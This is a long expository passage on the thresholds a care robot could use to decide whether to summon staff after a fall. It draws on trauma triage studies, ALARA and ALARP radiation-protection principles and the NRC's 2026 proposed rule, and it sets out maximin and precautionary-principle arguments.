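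Supporters of expected-harm rules can reply that explicit weights make self-serving choices easier to catch. If a robot maker publishes C and B, a regulator can calculate the threshold and check whether the robot follows it. With the robot's records, the regulator can also infer the weights the robot actually uses from the probability at which it starts calling. A company can weaken a precautionary rule just as easily, by loosening what counts as having "ruled out" an injury, and that leaves no number to challenge. But the advantage of explicit weights depends on how much information outsiders can get. OnStar and the General Motors Foundation supported the CDC panel's work, and the panel's members included staff from OnStar and BMW. That does not show that they skewed the threshold in their favour, but nobody outside the panel can check without the reasoning behind the 20%.

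## Overtriage and limits on missed injuries

Trauma services can set a triage rule by fixing the share of severe injuries they are willing to miss and accepting the false alarms that follow. They don't first have to agree how many needless trips to hospital are as bad as one missed injury. The American College of Surgeons limits missed severe injuries to 5%. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2026) gives the full target as a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 65% to 75%. A crew that met this target would send 25% to 35% of people without severe injuries to a major trauma centre, a hospital with trauma surgeons and other specialists available at all hours.

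Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues (2013), in *The Cost Of Overtriage*, explain that emergency services can't realistically reduce both missed injuries and false alarms by much, so US policy has put missed injuries first. The policy is precautionary because it caps missed injuries at 5% whatever the false alarms cost.

### Two meanings of overtriage

Overtriage can mean either the share of people without severe injuries whom a crew flags or the share of flagged people who are not severely injured. The College's 25% to 35% figure uses the first definition. The second rate also depends on how common severe injuries are, and it can be far higher for the same decisions.

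Newgard and colleagues collected records of 301,214 people whom ambulances took to 122 hospitals in seven regions of the western United States. Major trauma centres treated 119,823 (41.5%) of the 288,832 people without serious injuries. These patients made up 94% of everyone in the study whom those centres treated.

Comparing figures of different kinds can therefore mislead. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* (Nordestgaard, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports overtriage of 81% to 95% at four hospitals. This is the percentage of children scoring below 15 on the Injury Severity Score, among those who had a trauma team called for them. These figures are much higher than the American 41.5% but similar to the American 94%, which is the closer comparison. The Danish registry had no data on children for whom nobody called a team, so Nordestgaard and colleagues couldn't calculate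 undertriage or the first kind of overtriage. They also had severity scores for only 44% of the children.

Undertriage has the same problem, which can hide missed injuries. In the American data, the triage criteria missed 5,173 of the 12,382 seriously injured people, or 42%, but those 5,173 made up only 2.1% of the people classed as low-risk. A service that measured undertriage as a share of the people classed as low-risk could therefore claim to be well under a 5% ceiling. It could claim to be under the ceiling even if it never sent anyone to a major centre, because only 4.1% of all the patients were seriously injured.

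Another version, in the Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021), counts patients who met a hospital's criteria for a trauma team and did not get one. A patient whose hidden injury met none of the criteria would not count as missed. A robot maker that used this method could report no missed injuries if its robots always followed their own rule. A ceiling on missed injuries protects people with hidden injuries only if the maker counts every injured person, including those the robot left alone.

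### How close real triage comes to the target

MATTS tested 22 triage tools on the records of 2,607 adults taken to hospital by ambulance in four English regions between November 2019 and February 2020. In the random sample that Fuller and colleagues used to represent all such patients, the median age was 75 and 71% had fallen at ground level, so many of them resembled the man by the bed. Only 3.1% had major trauma, which an expert panel defined as an injury that would benefit from rapid care at a major trauma centre. *Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines* found the same share among 53,487 patients in the United States, defining major trauma as an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more.

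The most sensitive tool in MATTS had a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.76. Among 1,000 patients, 31 would have major trauma and 969 would not. The tool would identify about 22 of the 31 (0.72 × 31) and miss the other 9. It would also raise about 233 false alarms (0.24 × 969).

Fuller and colleagues identified this tool and three others as the best available trade-offs. The table below applies all four to the same 1,000 people. Its last column uses unrounded figures to compare each tool with the one above it, and the first tool with flagging nobody.

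| Tool | Injuries found | Injuries missed | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra injury found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma Score | 3 | 28 | 10 | 3 |
| MATTS specific | 11 | 20 | 48 | 5 |
| MATTS balanced | 18 | 13 | 126 | 12 |
| MATTS sensitive | 22 | 9 | 233 | 25 |

The most sensitive tool flags 24% of people without major trauma, which is slightly better than the College's target. But it misses 28% of people with major trauma, more than five times the limit, and over 90% of the people it flags do not have major trauma. In the prospective study, the American guidelines did no better on missed injuries. Their sensitivity was 66% and their specificity was 88%.

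Adding criteria helps only to a limited extent. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2024), in *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks*, applied London's full checklist to a nearly identical sample that also included children. The checklist includes discretionary items, which only prompt a crew to consider a major centre. When the researchers treated every item as decisive, sensitivity rose to 87%, still short of 95%, and the checklist flagged 71% of the people without major trauma.

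In practice, crews tended towards undertriage. They alerted a major centre and took the patient there in only 46.7% of major trauma cases, with a specificity of 94.5%. Their sensitivity fell from 80.6% for children under 16 to 22.7% for people over 90. Some of this fall may reflect doubt about how much older patients gain from a major centre, though the panel's definition already accounted for a patient's capacity to benefit. Under 1% of the patients whom crews did not take to a major centre with an alert went on to need an urgent trauma intervention, so many of the missed cases were not in immediate danger of death.

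### What the false alarms cost

Newgard and colleagues found that treating a minor injury cost $4,833 more at a top-level trauma centre than at an ordinary hospital, after adjusting for differences between patients. Of the 248,342 people classed as low-risk under the triage criteria, 85,155 (34.3%) still went to major centres. Sending all 85,155 to ordinary hospitals would have saved up to $136.7 million a year in the seven regions, at 2008 prices. Redirecting half would have saved about $67 million.

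The $136.7 million estimate covers people whom the criteria had already cleared and who went to major centres largely because they chose to or because one was nearby, so it should not be treated as the cost of the 5% ceiling. The estimate also assumes that ordinary hospitals could take them and that people with lesser injuries gain nothing from specialist care. For a robot maker, the finding suggests that a well-chosen threshold saves little if people ignore the result.

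*Cost-Effectiveness of Field Trauma Triage among Injured Adults* (2016) gives a closer estimate of what the ceiling on missed injuries costs. It compared three strategies using data on 79,937 adults in six US regions. The high-sensitivity strategy had a sensitivity of 98.6%, within the ceiling, but a specificity of only 17.1%. Current practice had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 64.0%, and the moderate strategy had 71.2% and 66.5%. Current practice cost $88,000 for each extra year of life in full health, compared with the moderate strategy. The high-sensitivity strategy cost $1,317,333 per extra year, far above the researchers' $100,000 limit for good value.

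By the same figures, moving to the high-sensitivity strategy would save 3.7 more lives a year for $8.78 million, or about $2.4 million per life. Moving to the moderate strategy would result in 5.2 more deaths and save $781,616, or about $150,000 per death. Someone could reasonably reject both moves, because the first is very expensive for each life saved and the second saves little money for each additional death.

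*An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) simulated an English trauma system with nine combinations of sensitivity and specificity. At a spending threshold of £20,000 for each extra year of life in full health, the most cost-effective tool was the one with 28% sensitivity described earlier. At £30,000, the upper end of the usual English range, it was a tool with 87.5% sensitivity and 62.8% specificity. Pollard and colleagues conclude that a cost-effective rule will initially miss at least 10% of severe cases. Local hospitals would later transfer around 30% of those patients, leaving about 7% of all severe cases without the best available care.

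This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. The base model assumes that only people with scores of 16 or more benefit from a major centre. If people with scores of 9 to 15 gain even a quarter as much, the most sensitive tool, which misses 0.2% of severe cases and flags nearly everyone, becomes the best choice at £30,000. These studies would count a call for a broken hip alone as a false alarm. A care robot should count it as an injury found, so its false alarm rate should be lower than an ambulance service's even if its judgement is no better.

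### The exchange rate hidden in a ceiling

A ceiling on missed injuries seems to avoid the question of how many false alarms one missed injury is worth. But tightening a rule to meet the ceiling always trades one for the other, at a rate anyone can calculate:

extra false alarms per extra injury found = (rise in the share of uninjured people flagged ÷ rise in sensitivity) × (number uninjured ÷ number injured)

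Moving from the balanced MATTS tool to the sensitive one raises sensitivity by 0.14 and the share of uninjured people flagged by 0.11. In a group of 31 injured and 969 uninjured people, this adds about 25 false alarms for each extra injury found. A service that makes this move implicitly treats a missed injury as at least 25 times as bad as a false alarm.

Fuller and colleagues conclude that the specific tool is the best choice if a service would accept between 6 and 16 false alarms for each injury found. The table above implies a slightly lower range, 5 to 12, probably because their weighted results correspond to a prevalence of about 2.5%.

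They compare tools by net benefit, which converts false alarms into an equivalent number of injuries found:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × odds at the call threshold

The care robot's illustrative threshold was 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. At those odds and a prevalence of 3.1%, the sensitive tool has a net benefit of 0.0176, equivalent to finding 17.6 injuries per 1,000 people with no false alarms. The equivalent figure is 11.2 per 1,000 for flagging everyone and 10.5 for the specific tool. Economists tend to favour the specific tool for choosing a hospital, but it would be a poor choice for a robot with these weights, slightly worse than flagging everyone.

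The overtriage rate climbs steeply as a rule approaches the limit on missed injuries. The table gives results from Pollard and colleagues' model for 100,000 patients, of whom 8,916 are severely injured. It counts everyone who reaches a major centre, including by later transfer.

| Sensitivity of the tool | Severely injured people who reach a major centre | Others who reach one | Extra others per extra severely injured person |
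|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% | 4,607 | 13,841 | – |
| 87.5% | 8,165 | 36,334 | 6 |
| 90.4% | 8,339 | 40,177 | 22 |
| 94.8% | 8,603 | 74,779 | 131 |

The last tool falls just short of the 5% ceiling. A committee that insisted on that ceiling would accept 131 needless admissions for each additional severely injured person who reached a major centre. The committee might think that worthwhile, but few people would guess the number from "no more than 5%".

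The robot faces the same choice with the man by the bed. Suppose a care home applied the 5% ceiling to 1,000 falls like his, 50 of which caused an urgent injury. The robot could miss only two of those injuries. If it didn't call staff when a person said they were fine, it would miss 15 injuries if 30% of injured people said so, and 35 if 70% did. With no other evidence, it would have to call staff for nearly everyone, whatever they said. This would add about 60 false alarms for each extra injury found in the first case and 26 in the second. Staff who consider a missed injury as bad as 49 needless visits would accept the second rate and reject the first, but the ceiling would require the robot to call in both cases.

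### Reasons to fix the ceiling first

One reason to set a limit on missed injuries is that calculations of the best trade-off can change greatly with their assumptions. In Pollard and colleagues' model, the best proportion of severe cases to miss is 72%, 12.5% or 0.2%, depending on the price put on a year of life and on whether moderate injuries benefit from specialist care, neither of which is settled. A care home that fixed a ceiling would at least know roughly how many injured residents its robot would leave without help, and could revise the ceiling when better evidence arrived.

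A service can also set a limit on missed injuries for each group of patients. If English services had to meet such a limit in every age group, their sensitivity of 22.7% in people over 90 would be an obvious failure, which the overall figure of 46.7% does not show.

A fixed limit also makes gradual decline easier to notice. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) studied 281,268 injured patients in a regional trauma system. Undertriage fell by 15.2% immediately after new guidelines were introduced, then rose by 2.4% a year for five years. If both figures are on the same scale, most of the improvement had been lost by the end of that period. An annual rise that small is easy to excuse unless someone has set a limit in advance. A robot maker would still need to prove that its robot met the limit.

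A robot can meet any ceiling on missed injuries by calling for help every time, so a ceiling works only alongside a limit on false alarms. The College sets both limits, but none of the 22 tools in MATTS met both. When a rule can't meet both, somebody has to decide which limit to relax. That requires weighing missed injuries against false alarms, which the ceiling was supposed to make unnecessary.

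Improving the test can relieve the conflict. *Optimal approach to improving trauma triage decisions* modelled two hypothetical programmes for US doctors. One made them better at recognising which patients needed a trauma centre, and cost $62,799 for each extra year of life in full health. The other made them more willing to transfer patients, and cost $104,975 for each further year gained beyond the first programme. These results depend on the effects assumed for each programme. In the model, willingness to transfer might become the better target if trauma centres were cheaper. A robot may therefore justify a stricter limit on missed injuries, because a false alarm that leads to a nurse's visit costs much less than one that leads to a hospital admission.

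### When injuries are rare

Ambulance crews mostly see people after someone has called for help. If a robot checks for injury after every bump or awkward grip, far fewer of the people it checks will be injured, so the same test will produce many more false alarms for each injury it finds. The table applies the most sensitive MATTS tool to 10,000 events. Its last column shows the downside of choosing that tool over the balanced one.

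| Share of events with an injury | Injuries found | Injuries missed | False alarms | False alarms per injury found | Extra false alarms per extra injury found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 360 | 140 | 2,280 | 6 | 15 |
| 3.1% | 223 | 87 | 2,326 | 10 | 25 |
| 1% | 72 | 28 | 2,376 | 33 | 78 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 3 | 2,398 | 333 | 785 |

Sensitivity is 72% in every row, so under a rule based only on the share of injuries missed, the tool would be equally good in all four settings, even though the last column rises fiftyfold. Under an expected-harm rule with a weight of 49 to 1, the sensitive tool would be best in the first two rows and the balanced one in the third. None of the four tools would be worth using in the last row, because even someone flagged by the Trauma Score, the most specific of them, would have only about a 1% chance of injury, below the 2% threshold. Staff who receive 333 false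 alarms for each real injury may also stop hurrying to respond.

The table is based on the assumption that the tool works equally well everywhere, which is unlikely. In MATTS, the tools had lower sensitivity and higher specificity for ground-level falls than for more violent events, and for older adults than for younger ones. For people aged 65 or over, a negative result from the specific tool lowered the estimated chance of major trauma only from 1.9% to about 1.5%. For even milder events, a robot might raise fewer false alarms and miss a larger share of injuries than the table suggests.

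Designers partly control how rare injuries are among the events a robot assesses, because they choose those events. Suppose a robot helps residents to stand 10,000 times and ten of them are injured, five in 100 obvious falls and five in the other 9,900 assists, perhaps because the robot grips too hard. Calling a nurse after every fall finds five injuries and raises 95 false alarms, or 19 for each injury. That meets a 5% limit on missed injuries if the limit covers only falls. If it covers all ten injuries, the robot can't miss any, and without further evidence it would have to call after every assist. Finding the other five injuries would then add 9,895 false alarms, or 1,979 for each injury. If a force sensor could narrow those assists to the 200 with the hardest grips, and all five injured people were among them, there would be 39 false alarms for each of these injuries.

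## ALARA and risk reduced as far as is reasonable

A ceiling on missed injuries is a fixed target that a service either meets or doesn't. Radiation protection has fixed dose limits too, but under ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") an organisation that meets them must still lower doses as far as is reasonable. A robot maker could apply the same rule to the risk of hidden injuries, but would have to decide what "reasonable" means.

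### The principle and the model behind it

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, bases its system on three principles. Justification means that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. Limits cap the dose that one person may receive. ALARA, which the commission calls optimisation, applies below those limits. ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* states that the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of each dose should all be as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and societal factors.

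ALARA makes sense only if small doses can do harm, because nobody would gain from reducing doses that were already harmless. The ICRP gives this reasoning in a consultation draft of its 2005 recommendations, where it presumes that even small additions to natural background radiation carry some probability of health effects. In the usual model, called linear no-threshold, the chance of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero.

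With a risk coefficient that US regulators use, the model is

chance of a fatal cancer = 0.00058 × dose in rem

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.62 rem a year, half of it from medical imaging. If 10,000 people each received 1 extra rem, the model would predict about six extra cancer deaths. But roughly 2,000 of them would die of solid cancers anyway, so a study could easily fail to detect the extra six. The model is therefore an assumption at low doses, and finding no statistically significant harm at those doses is weak evidence that none exists.

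### Putting a price on dose

Optimisation in its simplest mathematical form means choosing the protection that minimises

total cost = cost of protection + α × collective dose

Collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses, measured in person-rem, so 1 rem to one person counts the same as 0.1 rem to each of ten people. The constant α is the monetary value of avoiding one person-rem.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses such a value in its cost-benefit analyses. NRC (2022) raised it from $2,000 to $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars. The new figure comes from multiplying the value of a statistical life, $9.0 million, by the coefficient 0.00058. The revision includes a method for updating the value, so an analysis in today's prices would probably use a higher one.

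Suppose a plant is choosing between two radiation shields. The costs and doses here are invented.

| Option | Cost of shield | Collective dose | Dose at $5,200 per person-rem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $0 | 40 person-rem | $208,000 | $208,000 |
| Thin shield | $40,000 | 15 person-rem | $78,000 | $118,000 |
| Thick shield | $110,000 | 5 person-rem | $26,000 | $136,000 |

The thin shield has the lowest total. It costs $1,600 per person-rem averted, well below the $5,200 price, while upgrading to the thick shield would cost $7,000 for each further person-rem averted. ALARA would therefore require the thin shield but not the thick one, even though the thick one is safer.

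This calculation is an expected-harm rule because it multiplies the probability of a death by the value of avoiding it and compares the result with the cost of protection. People usually class ALARA as precautionary, and its caution comes from counting tiny doses as harmful without proof. It is milder than the precautionary principle because the duty to act can end when protection costs too much.

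### ALARP and gross disproportion

British safety law favours protection more strongly. Its standard is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and the leading definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The judgment, as quoted by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), requires the owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in "money, time or trouble". The owner may omit a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a measure is still compulsory when the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk.

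In HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the sacrifice is net of any savings the measure brings the company, such as lower costs for replacing equipment. A draft summary of the regulator's approach, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), from the association of British pipeline operators, puts the test as an inequality. A measure is not worth doing if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

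The disproportion factor starts at 1 and rises with the circumstances. According to slides from UKOPA (2006), it is rarely more than about 30. This range leaves much room for judgement, and no single factor would suit every robot.

Applied to the care robot, calling for help is the protective measure. With a disproportion factor F, the robot must call unless the expected cost, (1 − p) × C, is more than F times the expected benefit, p × B. The call threshold, C / (C + B), then becomes

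p > C / (C + F × B)

With C at 1 and B at 49, as before, a factor of 3 lowers the threshold from 2% to 1/148, or about 0.7%.

| Factor | Threshold | If his chance of injury is 3.7% | If it is 1.6% | If it is 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Call | Do not call | Do not call |
| 3 | 0.7% | Call | Call | Do not call |
| 10 | 0.2% | Call | Call | Call |
| 30 | 0.07% | Call | Call | Call |

With a factor of 3, the robot calls at both 1.6% and 3.7%, so its decision no longer depends on how often injured people deny being hurt. Staff must then accept up to 147 false alarms for each injury found, instead of 49.

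The robot would behave identically if its designers had set B at 147 and used no factor, so ALARP is an expected-harm rule with a weight added. Keeping the weight separate lets a regulator see which part of the threshold is an estimate of harm and which part is deliberate caution. But a separate weight can also apply the same caution twice, as it would if nurses chose 49 to be on the safe side and designers then multiplied it by 3.

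The factor is harder to defend in a care home than in a coal mine. A mine owner pays for the props and the miners bear the risk, which is a good reason to give harm to the miners extra weight. In a care home, a false alarm also harms residents, who have to wait longer for the nurse. Suppose half of C is harm to residents and half is money or trouble for the company. If the factor multiplies every harm to residents, including harm from false alarms, the threshold falls from 2% to only about 1.3%. A designer who applied the factor only to the man's possible injury would be protecting him by exposing the other residents to more harm.

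### The American retreat from ALARA

US policy is moving away from ALARA. In an executive order signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. WTOP News reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (July 2026) that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. The NRC published its proposed radiation rule that month and took comments until 31 August. By early December it had not finalised the rule, though it had finalised one on licensing hearings under the same order, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes. The radiation rule could take effect in early 2027.

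In the proposal, the NRC keeps the linear model, because it found no accepted alternative, and declines to call any dose free of cancer risk. It would nevertheless delete ALARA from its regulations and replace it with a "graded approach", in which set doses trigger set precautions. For example, the workers' limit would stay at 5 rem a year, and employers would have to train anyone expected to receive more than 0.1 rem, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Employers would no longer have a general duty to minimise doses below the limit, though plants could keep their existing programmes.

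The main complaint about ALARA is that "reasonable" has no agreed meaning. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh compares ALARA to telling drivers on a 55 mph road to go as slowly as is reasonably achievable, which might mean 50, 45 or 25. The NRC reports that plants' own spending benchmarks generally far exceed its official value per person-rem. It argues that people have come to expect any available dose reduction, whatever it costs.

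Some critics go further and reject the model. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) summarises an Idaho National Laboratory report, which found that studies had generally not shown significant harm below 10 rem received at low dose rates. The NRC's proposal, however, cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that the threshold for cancer, if one exists, would be no higher than 1 rem.

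Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Texas Public Radio that dropping ALARA would remove an incentive for companies to keep up practices that protect workers and the public. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses. The NRC and the industry reply that doses will stay far below the limits, partly because working in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive.

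The NRC's evidence shows that ALARA was badly applied but gives less support for abolishing it. A plant might be able to avert a person-rem, which the NRC itself values at $5,200, for a few hundred dollars, and under the graded approach it could be free to do nothing. Enforcing the $5,200 value would address the overspending and still require the cheap measures. The NRC considered clarifying what ALARA means instead, but decided that this would not solve the problem permanently.

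The quantified savings are also modest, about $10.5 million a year for the industry and its regulators together. At $5,200 per person-rem, they would be canceled out by an increase in collective dose of about 2,000 person-rem a year, or roughly one extra cancer death a year under the linear model. This calculation leaves out benefits that the NRC did not quantify, and updating the $5,200 figure would lower the break-even dose.

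### Choosing a robot's speed and force

ALARA transfers best to decisions a robot maker takes before anyone is hurt. The maker can reduce speed and grip force, like a radiation dose, a little at a time and for everyone, though with some disadvantage. If a slower arm would prevent three of the ten injuries in the earlier example of 10,000 assists, and each would have done 100 units of harm, slowing down averts 300 units, or 0.03 per assist. The slower speed is worthwhile if the extra time per assist is less than 3% as bad as a needless nurse's visit, or less than 9% with a disproportion factor of 3.

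Preventing an injury avoids all of its harm, while calling for help avoids only the harm that treatment can still prevent, which was half in the earlier example. Money spent on a gentler grip may therefore do more good than money spent on detecting injuries afterwards.

The radiation risks that ALARA addresses are assumed to rise in proportion to dose, starting from zero, but the risk of a torn spleen is unlikely to rise that way with a robot's force. Radiation protection separately classifies harms that appear only above a threshold dose as tissue effects, which a fixed limit can prevent. The existing contact limits for robots similarly protect against pain and bruising, but they cannot rule out a fall. A maker could reasonably use fixed limits for crushing and ALARA for loss of balance.

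Nieh's objection applies to robots too. Engineers would have to guess what speed counts as "as slowly as reasonably achievable", and an engineer who feared blame might choose one so slow that a resident gives up waiting and stands up without help. Engineers can apply the instruction once somebody has put a value on both the injury and the delay.

### Checks after a possible injury

The man by the bed has already either hit his head on the frame or missed it, so the robot can no longer reduce the force of any blow. It can still reduce the chance that an injury goes untreated. ALARA then means making easy checks as long as each one is worth the effort.

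Suppose his denial has lowered his chance of injury to 1.6%, just below the 2% threshold, and the robot can run a short check, such as asking him to describe what happened. The check raises concern for half of injured people and a tenth of uninjured ones. If it raises concern, the robot calls. If it doesn't, the robot can check something else. The table shows the value of each check on its own, assuming that each new check is equally good and independent of the last.

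| Check | Chance of injury beforehand | Chance if the check raises concern | Value of the check, in needless visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6% | 7.7% | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.9% | 4.4% | 0.13 |
| Third | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.03 |
| Fourth | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0 |

The fourth check is worthless because even a worrying result would leave him below the threshold. If each check annoys him one-twentieth as much as a needless visit, the robot should stop after two. The value of real checks would probably fall faster, because a man who hides one symptom may hide the next. With a disproportion factor of 3, the robot would skip the checks and call at once, because one check of this quality would miss too many injuries.

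The robot's decision depends on the threshold. "As low as reasonably achievable" adds a useful habit of looking for the next easy check, but a robot guided only by that phrase could not judge whether a tenth check was any less reasonable than a second.

### Radiation as a cost of checking

ALARA can also be a reason to avoid overtriage, because hospitals often use X-rays to look for hidden injuries. The ICRP's wording covers the number of people exposed as well as the dose to each, so every unnecessary scan matters. According to ICRPaedia, optimisation in medical imaging means using the lowest dose that serves the clinical purpose.

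A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis, which might reveal a bleeding spleen, delivers about 0.77 rem, compared with 0.002 rem for a chest X-ray. Under the linear model, that dose carries about a 1 in 2,200 chance of causing a fatal cancer, a harm worth about $4,000 per scan at the NRC's price. Scanning 1,000 uninjured people would cause 0.4 to 0.5 expected deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a bleed early lowered a patient's chance of dying by ten percentage points. Scanning would then do more harm than good when the chance of a bleed was below about 0.45%, even if it had no other drawbacks.

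These figures do not apply to head scans, which expose a different part of the body to a different dose, but the trade-off is the same. Each of the 182 extra false alarms under the stricter rule for older Europeans would expose someone to radiation for no benefit except reassurance. Age also matters, because the coefficient is an average and radiation-induced cancers usually take years to develop. A scan poses less radiation risk to a man of 78 than to a child, which is one reason doctors use separate scan-or-observe rules for children.

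Scanning more people would reduce missed injuries but increase radiation exposure, so a designer who wanted to minimize both would need a common scale of harm to decide how many people to scan. The conflict is weaker for a robot that calls a nurse, because the nurse's visit involves no radiation. If one needless visit in ten led to an abdominal scan, each false alarm would carry about a 1 in 22,000 chance of a fatal cancer. That chance would be ten times higher if the robot sent everyone straight to a hospital that scanned them all.

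## Assuming the worst, and the risk of paralysis

An ALARA calculation and an expected-harm rule both need at least a rough probability of injury. The man's 5% was based on patients who had all reached a hospital, and a sceptical nurse might refuse to apply it to someone who never left his bedroom. If she is right, the robot can list what may be wrong with him but has no usable probability for any of it. Decision theorists call this "uncertainty", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. They use "risk" when people know the probabilities and "ignorance" when nobody can even list the outcomes.

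### The argument for treating him as injured

The precautionary principle is meant for cases like this. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, gives a mild version: when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective protection. The Wingspread statement of 1998 is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures as soon as an activity raises threats of harm, and it makes the people behind the activity bear the burden of proof. Applied to the man by the bed, the argument goes like this:

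1. He may have an injury that is grave and irreversible.
2. Nobody can estimate the chance that he has one.
3. Having someone check him is cheap.
4. Therefore the robot should act as if he is injured, and call.

The first premise is true, since a few of the older Europeans who hit their heads died of the injury. But it would also be true after almost any stumble, so the robot can't use it to decide which stumbles matter.

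The second premise is the weakest. The nurse may distrust the 5% estimate, but she would hardly accept 90% or one in a million, and she would agree that the man is more likely to be hurt than one who sat down normally. The premise fits other cases better, such as a grip that no robot has used before, or an injury that the designers never thought to record.

The third premise, that the protective act is a small burden, depends on who comes. A visit from a nurse down the corridor is a small burden in the afternoon but a larger one at night if she is the only one on duty, and sending an ambulance is never a small one. The burden must also be small compared with the harm that the call might prevent. With the weights used earlier, the defender of precaution doesn't need to claim that the chance of injury is unknowable, only that it is probably above the 2% threshold. The argument is therefore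 strongest in cases where an expected-harm rule gives the same answer. When the burden is large, the third premise fails, and the robot still has no probability to work with.

### Maximin

Maximin is the usual way to turn the precautionary principle into a decision rule. The robot chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs to rank the outcomes but doesn't need their probabilities.

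The table uses the same invented weights as before, with 100 units of harm for an untreated injury. In the last two columns, the man is unhurt and a needless call keeps help from someone else, for a total harm of 100.

| Action | He is injured | He is unhurt | Unhurt, and someone else needs the ambulance | Unhurt, and another resident needs the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
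| Call the nurse | 51 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Call an ambulance | 31 | 6 | 100 | 6 |

If the designers consider only the first two columns, the worst outcomes are 100, 51 and 31, and the robot calls an ambulance. It would do so after every stumble, because maximin ignores the chance of injury. When they add the third column, the ambulance's worst outcome rises to 100 and the robot calls the nurse instead. With the fourth column, all three actions have a worst outcome of 100, so maximin ranks them equally.

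A related rule, minimax regret, does no better here. The regret of an action is the extra harm it does compared with the best action in the same column, and the robot picks the action with the smallest maximum regret. With two columns it calls the ambulance, with three it calls the nurse, and with all four it does nothing. Considering two more things that could go wrong has moved its decision from one extreme to the other. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, they would add only about 0.1 units to the expected harm of a call. At a 5% chance of injury, an expected-harm rule would choose the nurse whether the table had two, three or four columns.

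Defenders of maximin accept that it is a bad rule for general use. Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, limits it to situations that meet conditions he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions in his later version.

| Condition | The man by the bed |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the probabilities, or they are very insecure | Partly met, since 2% to 10% is a wide range but not a blank |
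| The decision-maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum | Met for one call, but doubtful for a policy of calling after thousands of stumbles |
| The rejected actions have unacceptable outcomes | Met, since he could die of an untreated bleed |
| The feared outcomes are realistic | Met, since falls like his do cause bleeds |

The third condition also requires the chosen action to guarantee an acceptable outcome. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where the buyer pays a small premium and is sure to be compensated. Calling a nurse improves the man's prospects but doesn't guarantee him an acceptable outcome. In the table, half the harm remains even if she comes, and some bleeds kill people who get help quickly.

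Gardiner observes that critics of the principle are often really arguing that its conditions are not met. This is probably what would happen in a care home, where staff would argue about how much they know about falls, and not about Rawls. *There is no core to precaution* rejects his approach altogether, on the grounds that no single decision rule captures what careful people do, and offers a handful of practices from navigation instead. (*There is no core to precaution* also doubts that precautionary principles can be ranked from weak to strong.)

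*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two separate reasons for paying extra attention to the worst case. The first is that people without precise probabilities should decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The robot would then use the 10% end of its range, but this reason weakens as better data arrive. The second is that bad outcomes deserve extra attention whatever their probability. This reason would still apply if the robot knew the exact probability, and it is more like the disproportion factor in British safety law.

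### When every option carries a danger

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), arguing that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option.

The man's case illustrates this problem. If the robot does nothing, he may bleed. If it calls an ambulance, the crew may be unavailable when someone else has a heart attack. In hospital he may catch an infection or fall again on an unfamiliar ward, and a scan would expose him to radiation. If the robot watches him for an hour first, any bleed could grow. A rule that required the robot to avoid all of these dangers would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

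Some versions of the principle have this problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one, proposed by the philosopher Martin Peterson in 2003, that rules out any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. In the man's case, it would rule out every option on the list.

The usual reply is that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that is easy to refute. His article for the Cato Institute makes clear that this strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage, whereas most actual formulations are. He also seems to assume that acting and not acting are about equally dangerous, which often isn't true. This reply works better for a chemical that might poison a river, where a ban would only cost money, than for an ambulance, where someone could die whichever choice is made.

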